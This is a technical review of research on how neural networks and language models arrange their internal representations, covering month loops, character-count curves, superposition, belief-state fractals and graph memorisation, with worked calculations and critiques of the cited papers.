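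Training breaks the symmetry between directions. When Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on either side of a wavy line in the plane, magnification had no clear relation to the line at first, but by the end it was greatest near the line. They then gradually blended an image of a handwritten 7 into a 6. A trained network magnified the middle of this path, close to where its answer changed, more than the ends. A 34-layer image network did the same between a horse and a frog, and the difference in magnification grew with depth. It also magnified areas around misplaced boundaries, so the stretching follows the network's own decisions. But blended images are unrealistic, and these paths sample very little of the input space. Linear networks, whose training theorists can solve exactly, can't show this effect because a linear map has the same metric everywhere.

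Brandon and colleagues trained a network with four tanh units on inputs from a torus made of two circles, (cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂). Each angle counted as "on" for half of its circle, and the network had to report whether exactly one angle was on. When the on/off boundaries were at 0° and 180°, the answer depended only on the signs of the two sines. Training brought the weights on both cosines close to zero, which folded both circles flat.

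A single unit that computes tanh(3 sin θ) spaces the points of a circle unevenly. Its output changes at a rate of 3 per radian at θ = 0, where the answer switches, but only 0.12 at 45° and zero at 90°. Most of the circle therefore ends up in two groups, with few points between them. Similarly, a network that only has to tell whether a photograph of a valley dates from the warm or the cold half of the year could put spring and autumn in the same place.

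Whether the fold happens depends on the size of the starting weights. With large weights, in the lazy regime, the network kept a random high-dimensional projection of all four inputs, including the cosines that the task doesn't need. This preserved more of the input's shape, but the network generalised worse. It failed on a part of the torus that Brandon and colleagues had withheld from training, while networks with small starting weights succeeded there.

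### Limited width and ringing

An activation vector has to hold many quantities at once, so each gets only a few dimensions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represents 150 character counts in about six dimensions. Having so few dimensions can make a curve ripple. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* shows this with 150 ideal vectors, which ripple when the calculation keeps only the top five eigenvectors of their similarity matrix.

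Since the matrix is circulant, the eigenvectors are waves. For a smooth peak of similarity, the top five are the constant, the pair with one cycle and the pair with two. The remaining similarity between two counts separated by an angle θ is proportional to

λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos θ + 2λ₂ cos 2θ.

Suppose the ideal similarity falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 15 counts, or 36 degrees. The three eigenvalues are then in the ratio 1 : 0.97 : 0.88. Rescaling the shortened vectors to length one gives these similarities:

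| Counts apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal vectors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five dimensions | 1 | 0.66 | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.17 |

A few waves can't reproduce a narrow peak on a flat baseline, so the similarity overshoots below zero and comes back up, an effect engineers call ringing. The ripples arise because the curve goes once around one circle while it goes twice around another.

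A standard theorem shows that no other five-dimensional vectors have inner products closer to the ideal ones in the least-squares sense. The paper calls rippled representations optimal for this reason, but they are optimal for a target that already encodes the order by making each vector resemble those for neighbouring counts. Limited width therefore bends the curve, but the order of the points comes from the target. If the target instead required all 150 vectors to be perpendicular, the similarity matrix would have equal eigenvalues, and any five directions would do as well as the smooth waves.

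The same applies to the paper's simulation, which places 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and fixes their circular order beforehand. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on each side in that order and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve without PCA. In three dimensions the curve looks like the seam of a baseball, similar to Modell and colleagues' plots of colours and dates.

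Karkada and colleagues use the same mathematics to derive waves from word counts. Both accounts keep the leading eigenvectors of a table of similarities and drop the rest, but their table records how often words appear together, while the other describes which values the model needs to tell apart. Both accounts produce ripples, so finding ripples doesn't distinguish them, but the relative strengths of the waves might. The two-cycle pair has 90% as much variance as the one-cycle pair in the example above, and about a third as much in the earlier example for months.

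The accounts also suit different concepts. For character counts, the need to tell one count from another is the more natural starting point, because no token means "42 characters into the line" and the co-occurrence table therefore has no row for it. The co-occurrence account is better suited to months, because researchers can measure the word co-occurrences in advance but would have to guess how much precision the model needs.

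Attention limits how a model can build a curve that represents a count. If a head gives weight a to the last line break, it gives the remaining 1 − a to ordinary tokens. When the line break contributes a vector u and the ordinary tokens contribute v on average, the head's output is au + (1 − a)v, which stays on a straight line as a varies with the count. To produce a curve without using the neurons in the layer, the model must add the outputs of several heads whose attention shifts at different counts.

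### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied limited width in a small network. The network compresses a list x of n features into m numbers, with m less than n, by computing Wx, then approximates the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each feature is zero most of the time and independent of the others. After training, the columns of W, which are the features' vectors, often form regular shapes. For example, five features in two dimensions can form a pentagon.

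A pentagon's corners form a ring, so crowding can arrange unrelated features in a circle. But if the features are interchangeable, every order around the circle gives the same loss. Twelve interchangeable months, for example, could go around it in 19,958,400 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) includes a version by Chris Olah and Josh Batson in which the features do have an order, with many of them spaced evenly around a circle. Each data point has a random angle θ and strength m. For that data point, the feature at angle φ has the value m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| is at most πℓ/2, and zero otherwise. The length scale ℓ determines how many neighbouring features are active together.

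This choice also affects how many dimensions the circle needs. When ℓ is 1, half the circle is active at once, and the one-cycle wave in the data has 5.6 times the power of the two-cycle wave. When ℓ is 0.1, only a twentieth of the circle is active and the two waves are almost equally strong, so a model that drops the second loses far more. Olah and Batson describe an "emergent discretization", in which discrete units come to represent a continuous range of features. They call the results extremely preliminary and suspect that this effect at the smallest length scale is a failure of optimisation. In this model too, the order comes from the data, because neighbouring features are active together.

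Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, return to independent features and explain the regular shapes. They use a quantity from the original paper, the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

In a regular pentagon, each feature has a share of 2/5 of a dimension. The shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, and in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally important and equally sparse features, their total came close to that limit. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the total equals the limit, the features split into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. Within each group, the vectors cover every direction of the subspace equally.

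The theorem assumes that the model uses its full capacity, which has been observed but not derived. That gradient descent keeps these arrangements stable is only a hypothesis. The theorem also doesn't determine the order of the features, since twelve evenly spaced points on a circle satisfy it in any order.

The earlier example of the months doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Its waves have different strengths, so each month's vector combines several eigenvectors with different eigenvalues. The twelve shares add up to less than half of the 11 dimensions that the vectors span. This calculation includes only the months, but in a real model they share their dimensions with other words. Still, the theory seems better suited to large sets of unrelated features than to graded concepts. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together from features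 that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week. Independent features can share dimensions only for the first reason.

### Normalisation

Most current language models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each block of the network processes it. Apart from learned scale factors, this places the vectors on a sphere. A straight line through the origin collapses to two opposite points, and any other straight line becomes an arc shorter than a semicircle.

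*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* gives normalisation as one reason not to store a character count along a single direction. Normalisation rescales every vector to the same length, which turns a straight line into an arc no longer than a semicircle. Even if 150 counts were spread evenly over a semicircle, neighbours would be only 1.2 degrees apart, and the points from a straight line would be spread unevenly. If the line passes the origin at a distance of 1 and the counts are 0.1 apart, neighbours are 5.7 degrees apart in the middle after normalisation, but only 0.1 degrees apart at the ends. If the counts were spaced evenly around a full circle, neighbours would be 2.4 degrees apart. On a curve that also goes twice around a second circle of the same size, they would be 3.8 degrees apart.

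How much normalisation bends a line depends on the rest of the activation vector. The other information in the vector adds a large component that moves the line far from the origin, and a short line that far out stays almost straight when projected onto a sphere. Normalisation therefore makes very long lines impractical but does not force short ones to bend.

Architecture can also complicate measurement. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues examined image networks trained without labels, using either Barlow Twins or SimCLR. The Barlow Twins networks magnified the areas near class boundaries, but the SimCLR networks showed no clear pattern. SimCLR normalises its output vectors, and the researchers tentatively suggest that ordinary straight-line distance may be the wrong measure for them.

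### Residual connections and weight decay

A residual, or skip, connection adds a block's input x to its output f(x). Suppose that for any two inputs, the values of f differ by at most c times the distance between the inputs, with c less than 1. The sums are then between 1 − c and 1 + c times as far apart as the inputs, so the block can't fold a loop onto itself or collapse it to a point. A plain layer has no such lower limit. Trained networks need not keep c below 1, so the connection makes it easy to preserve a shape but doesn't guarantee it.

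Some evidence suggests that shapes travel through transformers this way. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, cite Razzhigaev and others, who found that the outputs of adjacent transformer layers are nearly linear functions of each other, and less so without residual connections. An invertible linear map can squash a loop but can't break or fold it. If the lookup table already contains a loop of months, this near-linearity helps explain why later layers have one too, but not how the loop got into the table.

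The "geometric continuity" in Jeong and colleagues' title is a property of weight matrices, and their experiments don't measure how a concept's representations are arranged. They find the input direction to which each layer's matrix responds most strongly and compare it with the corresponding direction for the next layer. In 16-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, the average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.96 with residual connections and ReLU, 0.36 without the residual connections, and 0.26 without the ReLU.

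One proposed explanation for why adjacent layers read from similar directions is that residual connections give them similar gradients, and the ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately, stops them from drifting into differently rotated coordinate systems. The months could still lie along those directions in any order. In a small transformer, removing the nonlinearity from the neuron layers lowered the similarity for one type of matrix from 0.66 to 0.37 and changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 3%.

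Weight decay is part of training more than architecture, but it acts like a soft limit on width. Adding a penalty (μ/2)‖W‖² to the word-vector model's loss, ‖WWᵀ − M*‖²/4, lowers each eigenvalue of WWᵀ from λ to λ − μ and removes every component with λ below μ. In the months example, the first three pairs of waves have squared amplitudes of 0.288, 0.092 and 0.043. If μ is 0.04 in the same units, these fall to 0.248, 0.052 and 0.003, and the remaining, weaker waves disappear. The first pair's share of the variance rises from 61% to 82%. The loop becomes flatter, but the months stay in the same order.

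### Similar shapes in different networks

If networks with different architectures learn the same shapes, the architecture probably isn't the cause. In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that representations converge as networks become more capable, even between image and language models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that part of the evidence is an artefact. Many similarity measures compare all the inner products or distances in one model with those in another. In a finite sample, wider networks score higher on these measures even if their activations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances of a good match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly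 shuffled which image went with which text, found the best match each time, and counted only how far the score for the real pairs exceeded this chance level.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. For a measure that compares only each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

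*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes both the scale and whether distances count. The paper therefore introduces a measure that spans the whole dataset without comparing distances. For each model, it joins all the items in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that two models share. After the same correction, this agreement also generally grew with model size.

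They then weighted each shared link by how closely the models agreed on its length. When the weighting cut a link's credit by about 60% for a 10% difference in length, the neighbour measure kept 39% of its value and the tree measure kept 35%. The growth with model size also faded, which is more informative than the lower scores because a stricter rule necessarily lowers them.

Unless some distances are tied, the tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half its links are local. This may account for much of the 0.97 correlation that You and colleagues found between the two measures. Their case that distances converge less than neighbours is stronger than their case that the agreement extends to the whole dataset.

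For the months, the same pattern would mean that models share the calendar order but differ in how round or rippled the loop is. We would expect this if the data determined the order, and the architecture and training determined the loop's exact shape. But the 204 pairs are weak evidence for this, because all the models are transformers with attention, residual connections and normalisation, and these shared components could partly explain their agreement.

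The word2vec model has no attention, residual connections, normalisation or nonlinear hidden layer. Yet the theory of its training, applied to word co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia, predicts a loop of months in calendar order like the one in Gemma 2 2B, so the loop doesn't require any of those components. The curve of character counts has no counterpart in word vectors, because a lookup table can't add up the lengths of the tokens in a line. To form that curve, a network needs attention or some other way to carry information from one token to the next.

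## Experiments that vary the training data or procedure

The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a quantity that the model has to infer from the text. Nobody can list all such quantities for ordinary text, but researchers who generate the training data know exactly what a network has to infer. They can change the data, the network or the training and see whether the shape of the representation changes too. Biderman and colleagues recommend comparing training runs in this way, as well as following a single run step by step. They cite a study in which the syntactic complexity of the training text determined whether a model learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

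### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a few internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens. One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or a 1 chosen at random each time. Its three states are the three positions in the pattern.

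An observer who starts reading in the middle doesn't know the current position, and can at best keep a probability for each state. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state. Let η be the belief as a row of numbers, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾𝟏),

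where 𝟏 is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities sum to one.

A belief contains more than the next token's probabilities. After "01", the next token must be the random one. After "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token is 0 with probability 1/2, but the token after that is certain to be 0 after "01" and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 after "10". A predictor that treated the two contexts as the same would lose accuracy one step later, so to predict well at every step it has to distinguish all contexts that give different probabilities for future tokens.

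This argument holds strictly for recurrent networks, which carry all their information about earlier tokens forward in one vector. A transformer can access the earlier tokens and recompute the belief, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim about transformers as a hypothesis to test.

Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. An observer who starts in the middle moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after seeing an A, then to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) after seeing a B. Each token's update maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one nearer to one corner. Applying the three updates in every possible order puts triangles inside triangles, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

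Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations on these sequences. They computed the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the beliefs. The map recovered the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

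The controls show that the fit is not an artefact, but Mess3 is a weak test of whether beliefs matter, because its next-token probabilities form the same fractal as the beliefs. The probability of each token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the matching state. Since the output layer is linear, any model that predicts well must make the logarithms of these probabilities linearly readable, up to a shared constant. The last layer must therefore contain at least a distorted copy of the fractal.

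Another process, RRXOR, separates the two explanations. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. No single layer contained this geometry, so Shai and colleagues had to concatenate the activations of all layers. A linear map from so many dimensions can easily overfit 36 clusters, and the paper describes the shuffling control only for Mess3.

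### Why needing the information doesn't fix its geometry

A network that has to carry a probability p from one layer to another could store p or p³ along a line, or store p as a position on a spiral. Later layers with suitable weights could recover p from any of these. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the past tokens that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. This definition allows the same freedom, because any one-to-one transformation of a belief state is also a belief state.

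Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with weights chosen by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require this geometry, and something about training must favour it.

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, so it is unclear at first which triangle a network should represent. Shai and colleagues point to a canonical representation of any process, built from the probabilities of all possible future sequences. This gives a preferred set of coordinates but doesn't explain why gradient descent would make them linearly readable. The researchers also didn't test whether the transformer uses the geometry to update its beliefs. Their processes had three to five states and two or three tokens. For ordinary text, a full list of beliefs would need more dimensions than any model has, so a model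 would have to compress it.

### Separate subspaces for independent processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied how representing independent processes separately can save dimensions. They ran five independent processes at once, each with a three-dimensional belief, and combined the five outputs into a single token. The 432 possible tokens were arbitrary numbers, so nothing in a token showed that it combined several outputs. Five separate beliefs vary in only 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for a joint belief over all 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

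A linear probe can't tell whether a network represents its beliefs about each process separately or jointly. If the beliefs about two processes are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), the joint belief is (0.42, 0.28, 0.18, 0.12), and adding the first two numbers recovers the 0.7. A probe for one process would therefore succeed in either case, so the researchers counted dimensions instead. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135.

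Neither limited width nor weight decay explains the preference for separate subspaces. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint version, gave similar results, and none of the networks had weight decay. The preference appeared even when the processes depended on each other and separate beliefs gave worse predictions. The networks first learned the separate version and added dimensions later.

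The form of the output layer may partly explain this. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A linear output layer can add these terms from five separate subspaces, so separate subspaces are enough at the last layer. Many searches for manifolds assume that each concept has its own subspace, and the result supports this assumption, at least for concepts that vary independently.

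Training the internal weights seems to matter as well. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares recurrent networks on a task that requires accumulating evidence about hidden variables. In one network, the internal weights stayed random and training changed only the input and output weights. This network represented the variables separately after one observation but had mixed them by the last. A fully trained network kept them separate throughout.

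### A graph learned one link at a time

A network that only has to memorise which months are next to each other could leave the twelve month vectors at the corners of a simplex and store the twelve links in a weight matrix. It would answer perfectly without forming a loop. A theory of why the loop forms therefore has to explain why training doesn't stop at such a solution.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, study this choice in general. Their networks memorise a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. In the solution they call associative memory, the score for node v after node u is

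Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ,

where Φ(u) is the vector for u and the sum runs over all linked pairs a, b. If the node vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the score is 1 for linked nodes and 0 for all others. The vectors themselves hold no information about the graph. In the rival solution, geometric memory, the score is simply Φ(u) · Φ(v), so the arrangement of the vectors has to encode the links.

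Their main experiment uses a graph in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead from one central node. The training data contain every link, in both directions, as a pair of tokens. For 75% of the paths, the network also learns to predict the first node after the centre when given the node at the outer end. The test uses the remaining paths, for which the training data contain only single links. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, both a transformer and Mamba, a sequence model without attention, reached accuracies of up to 100%. With n paths, a random guess would be right with a probability of about 1/n.

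With associative memory, the network would have to look up as many as ten links one after another, and learning such a chain from its final answer alone is extremely hard. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors at their random starting values, the transformer still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. When the vectors were trainable, nodes on the same path ended up with vectors close together. The network could then find the answer in one step, by picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector was most similar to that of the given node.

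The same effect is clearer in small graphs. The researchers trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a simple network without attention or residual connections on the links of a ring of 15 nodes, a four-by-four grid and two other graphs. In the transformer trained on the ring, the similarity between nodes fell gradually with distance around the ring, although the training data contained only links between neighbours. They checked this in tables of cosine similarities, because a plot can show a smooth curve even when each node's vector resembles only those of its immediate neighbours.

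### Why the usual explanations fall short

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the geometry formed even when they trained networks only on single links, so it does not require training on questions about whole paths. These networks could then learn the path task to high accuracy, though their accuracy usually fell again as training continued.

Limited capacity doesn't explain the geometry either. In theory, a layer of the width used in the experiments can store about 160,000 links by associative lookup, enough for the large graphs. Lookup was also shown directly to work on the small graphs, where training the single layer between input and output, with the node vectors frozen, was enough to memorise every link. Geometry still appeared in wide networks trained without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

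Gradient descent doesn't seem to find the geometric solution sooner than a lookup. In wide networks, a lookup formed in two steps, while geometry took a hundred or more. The two-step result comes from networks with frozen node vectors, so it doesn't directly show what happens when everything trains at once. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models fitted individual facts long before their representations became organised.

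The last candidate explanation is simplicity, which works well when data contain regularities that let a short rule replace a long list. But no link in these graphs can be predicted from the others, and the graphs have about as many links as nodes. By the paper's count, a lookup table for the ring of 15 nodes takes 15 log₂ 15, or about 59 bits, if it stores each link in one direction, and twice that if it stores both. A circle takes 30 log₂ 7.5, or about 87 bits.

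Comparing the size of the weights leads to a similar conclusion. The paper proves that neither solution has more than a small constant advantage in its estimates for such graphs, but its estimate for the geometric solution is only a lower bound, and a flat circle needs more. For a node on the ring to score its neighbours at least 1 higher than the nodes two steps away, the circle's squared radius must be at least 1/(cos 24° − cos 48°), or 4.1. The squared lengths of the 15 vectors add up to about 61. A lookup that stores both directions needs 30, plus 15 for the fixed node vectors, for a total of 45.

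These arguments rule out only the straightforward versions of each explanation, as the paper acknowledges. A subtler measure of simplicity might still favour geometry. The result also depends on the starting weights. With small starting vectors (a standard deviation of 0.02 per number), the simple network learned a geometric solution for the ring even without weight decay or dropout. With a standard deviation of 1 and a low learning rate, it learned a pure lookup, but raising the learning rate or adding strong weight decay or dropout led it to a geometric solution again.

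In linear networks, too, small starting weights lead to large changes in the hidden vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues advise against calling the lookup a case of lazy training, because the weights that store it have to move a long way. Still, small starting weights seem the most promising place to look for the missing explanation, though nobody has yet proved that they lead a deep network from the lookup to the geometry.

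### How neighbours can determine a whole ring

The geometry contains information about distant nodes because it favours the leading eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix A, which records the links between nodes. The entries of A count one-step routes, those of A² count two-step routes, and those of higher powers count longer routes. Raising A to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues to the same power, so the largest eigenvalues increasingly dominate as the routes get longer.

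If each month is linked to itself and its two neighbours, the wave with one cycle a year has eigenvalue 2.73 and the wave with two cycles has eigenvalue 2. For six-step routes, the eigenvalues are 416 and 64. The slower wave, which places the months in a circle, therefore carries the most information about distant pairs. Keeping that wave and dropping the faster ones recovers the circular order of the months from a list of neighbours.

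Without links from each month to itself, the table also has large negative eigenvalues. The wave that alternates between +1 and −1 has eigenvalue −2. Some networks learn such waves, which separate neighbours and bring together nodes that are two steps apart, so their plots zigzag. Adding self-links mostly removed the zigzags.

To find out why slow waves dominate, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a model that consists only of a table of node vectors V. The model predicts a node's neighbours from the inner products VVᵀ and is trained with the cross-entropy loss. Even when the vectors had 100 dimensions and the graph was small, training left only a few leading eigenvectors, and just two for the ring. By contrast, the word-vector model with squared error keeps every component with a positive eigenvalue, given enough dimensions and training time.

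Gradient descent changes V at a rate proportional to CV, where

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

D⁻¹A holds the correct probabilities and P holds the model's current ones. If the starting vectors are long and nearly perpendicular, each node at first predicts itself, so P is close to the identity matrix. For twelve months in a ring without self-links, the wave with k cycles then changes at a rate proportional to 2(cos(2πk/12) − 1). This expression equals −0.27 for one cycle, −1 for two and −4 for six, so all the waves shrink, and those with more cycles shrink faster. As the vectors become more alike, the predictions spread out and the rate for waves with few cycles rises to zero, so those waves stop shrinking.

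The paper supports this account with measurements and a partial proof, but does not establish exactly where training ends. On some graphs, very long training may also collapse all the nodes towards a single point.

For the ring of months, however, we can work out the solution with the lowest loss. The loss is a convex function of the table of inner products, and that table can't have negative eigenvalues. At a flat circle with a squared radius of about 4.07, the rate of change is zero for the one-cycle waves and negative for every faster wave, so adding any faster wave would raise the loss. The flat circle therefore has the lowest loss, no matter how many dimensions the model has.

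It is not very accurate. Given a month, the model assigns a probability of about 41% to that same month, 24% to each neighbour and 5% to each month two steps away. The correct probabilities are 50% for each neighbour. A lookup would be more accurate, but this model can't express one because it uses the same vectors for inputs and outputs, with no matrix between them. Sharing vectors is therefore itself a pressure towards geometry. This calculation doesn't extend to deep networks, which can express the lookup but often learn geometry anyway.

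The puzzle may also be harder to resolve for these graphs than for language. Ordinary text contains evidence about the calendar in many redundant forms, which is why the loop survives when researchers delete the counts for every pair of months. A lookup table of all that evidence would take much longer to describe than a circle, so limited capacity or a bias toward simplicity could still produce the loop in language models. The graph experiments show that a network can form a loop without either of these pressures.

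### Graphs given in the prompt

A transformer trained on prompts that each list the links of a new graph of paths can't find the first node and picks a path at random, even on tiny graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast this with their own networks, which had memorised the graph in their weights. Yet language models also form geometric representations of graphs that appear only in a prompt.

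*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park et al., 2025) assigns unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" to the nodes of a square grid, a ring or a hexagonal grid. The prompt lists the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring nodes for the grids, and random pairs of neighbours for the ring. As with Wurgaft and colleagues' grid of words, the model's vectors rearrange to match the graph, although the model's weights don't change.

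*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether models can use the arrangement. It measures how similar the vectors of linked words are and how well distances between vectors match distances in the graph. In one condition, the model has to continue the walk immediately. In another, an instruction comes between the walk and the prediction, so the model has to carry the arrangement over several tokens. Models struggle to use the arrangement even when their activations encode the graph. In some models, the arrangement forms early in the prompt and then deteriorates.

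A simple mechanism could produce an arrangement that the model can't use. An attention head might only add the previous word's vector to the current one. On a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average vector becomes its own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors. For twelve words on a ring whose vectors start out perpendicular, the variance along a wave with k cycles is proportional to (1 + cos(2πk/12))². The one-cycle pair holds 50% of the variance and the two-cycle pair 32%, so PCA shows a loop in the right order. Copying one word is enough to create this loop, even if no later layer uses it. To show that a model has learned something more, an experiment would have to remove the effect of copying.

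### The same correlations at different widths

Prieto and colleagues also tested whether the data alone determine the shape, using an artificial dataset with twelve features whose correlations form a cycle. A small network compressed the twelve values into m numbers and then reconstructed them through a ReLU. The correlations were the same in every run, but the result depended on m:

| Numbers in the middle layer | Arrangement of the twelve feature vectors |
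|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle in cyclic order |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | All perpendicular |

The reason lies in how the network reconstructs a feature. For every other feature j, its estimate of feature i includes an extra term, wᵢ · wⱼ times the value of j, where wᵢ is the vector for feature i. Elhage and colleagues' original account of superposition treats these terms mainly as noise that the ReLU has to remove. But if two features usually occur together, the extra term helps. "December" in a text makes "Christmas" more likely, so it is useful for the presence of one to raise the estimate of the other. Elhage and colleagues had already found that a network with room for only one of two correlated features a and b stores their combination (a + b)/√2.

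With more dimensions, the network can keep the features apart. It can store two features in one dimension by giving them opposite vectors, since the ReLU turns the unwanted negative value into zero. The vectors must have a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to about 12. Projecting onto the m strongest components of the data gives a total of only m. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours the circle. This is consistent with Prieto and colleagues, who found more cyclic arrangements in networks trained with weight decay.

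The researchers found similar effects in 10,000-word vocabularies from Wikipedia text. PCA on the twelve month words gave a circle, both for the raw data and for the vectors of a network with 1,000 dimensions. Clusters of words with related meanings were clear at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

A wide network lost the cycle in this experiment, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks formed a ring of 15 nodes in 512 dimensions. The two tasks require different outputs. An autoencoder has to reproduce its input words, so in a wide enough network the best solution treats every word separately. The graph networks have to predict a node's neighbours, so their task always relates one node to another. Language models also predict words from other words, so in this respect they are closer to the graph networks than to the autoencoder.

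### The same output from different training

Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, demonstrates this with networks that each produce a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the activity of any hidden unit can also be displayed as a picture. Some of the networks evolved as people repeatedly chose images they found interesting, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the hidden units of the evolved networks were much more orderly.

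According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, ordinary training tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured when the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces. For example, a network might use one set of month vectors for birthdays and an unrelated set for the weather. A representation is entangled when behaviours that should be independent influence each other.

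The comparison is hard to extend to language models. A network that draws one picture never has to handle a new input, so it gains nothing from a representation that generalises. The evolved and trained networks also differed in both the search method and the sequence of goals, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis in terms of interventions but doesn't test it. Two representations may produce the same outputs and still respond differently when someone changes part of them. Shai and colleagues' experiments are evidence against the hypothesis, because gradient descent gave each independent process its own subspace. Their networks had to predict endless new sequences, which may have made an orderly representation worth learning. One could test the hypothesis on a language model's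 loop of months by overwriting the position the model uses in calendar questions and checking whether its answers about seasons and birthdays also change. If they didn't, the model would probably have separate representations of the calendar.
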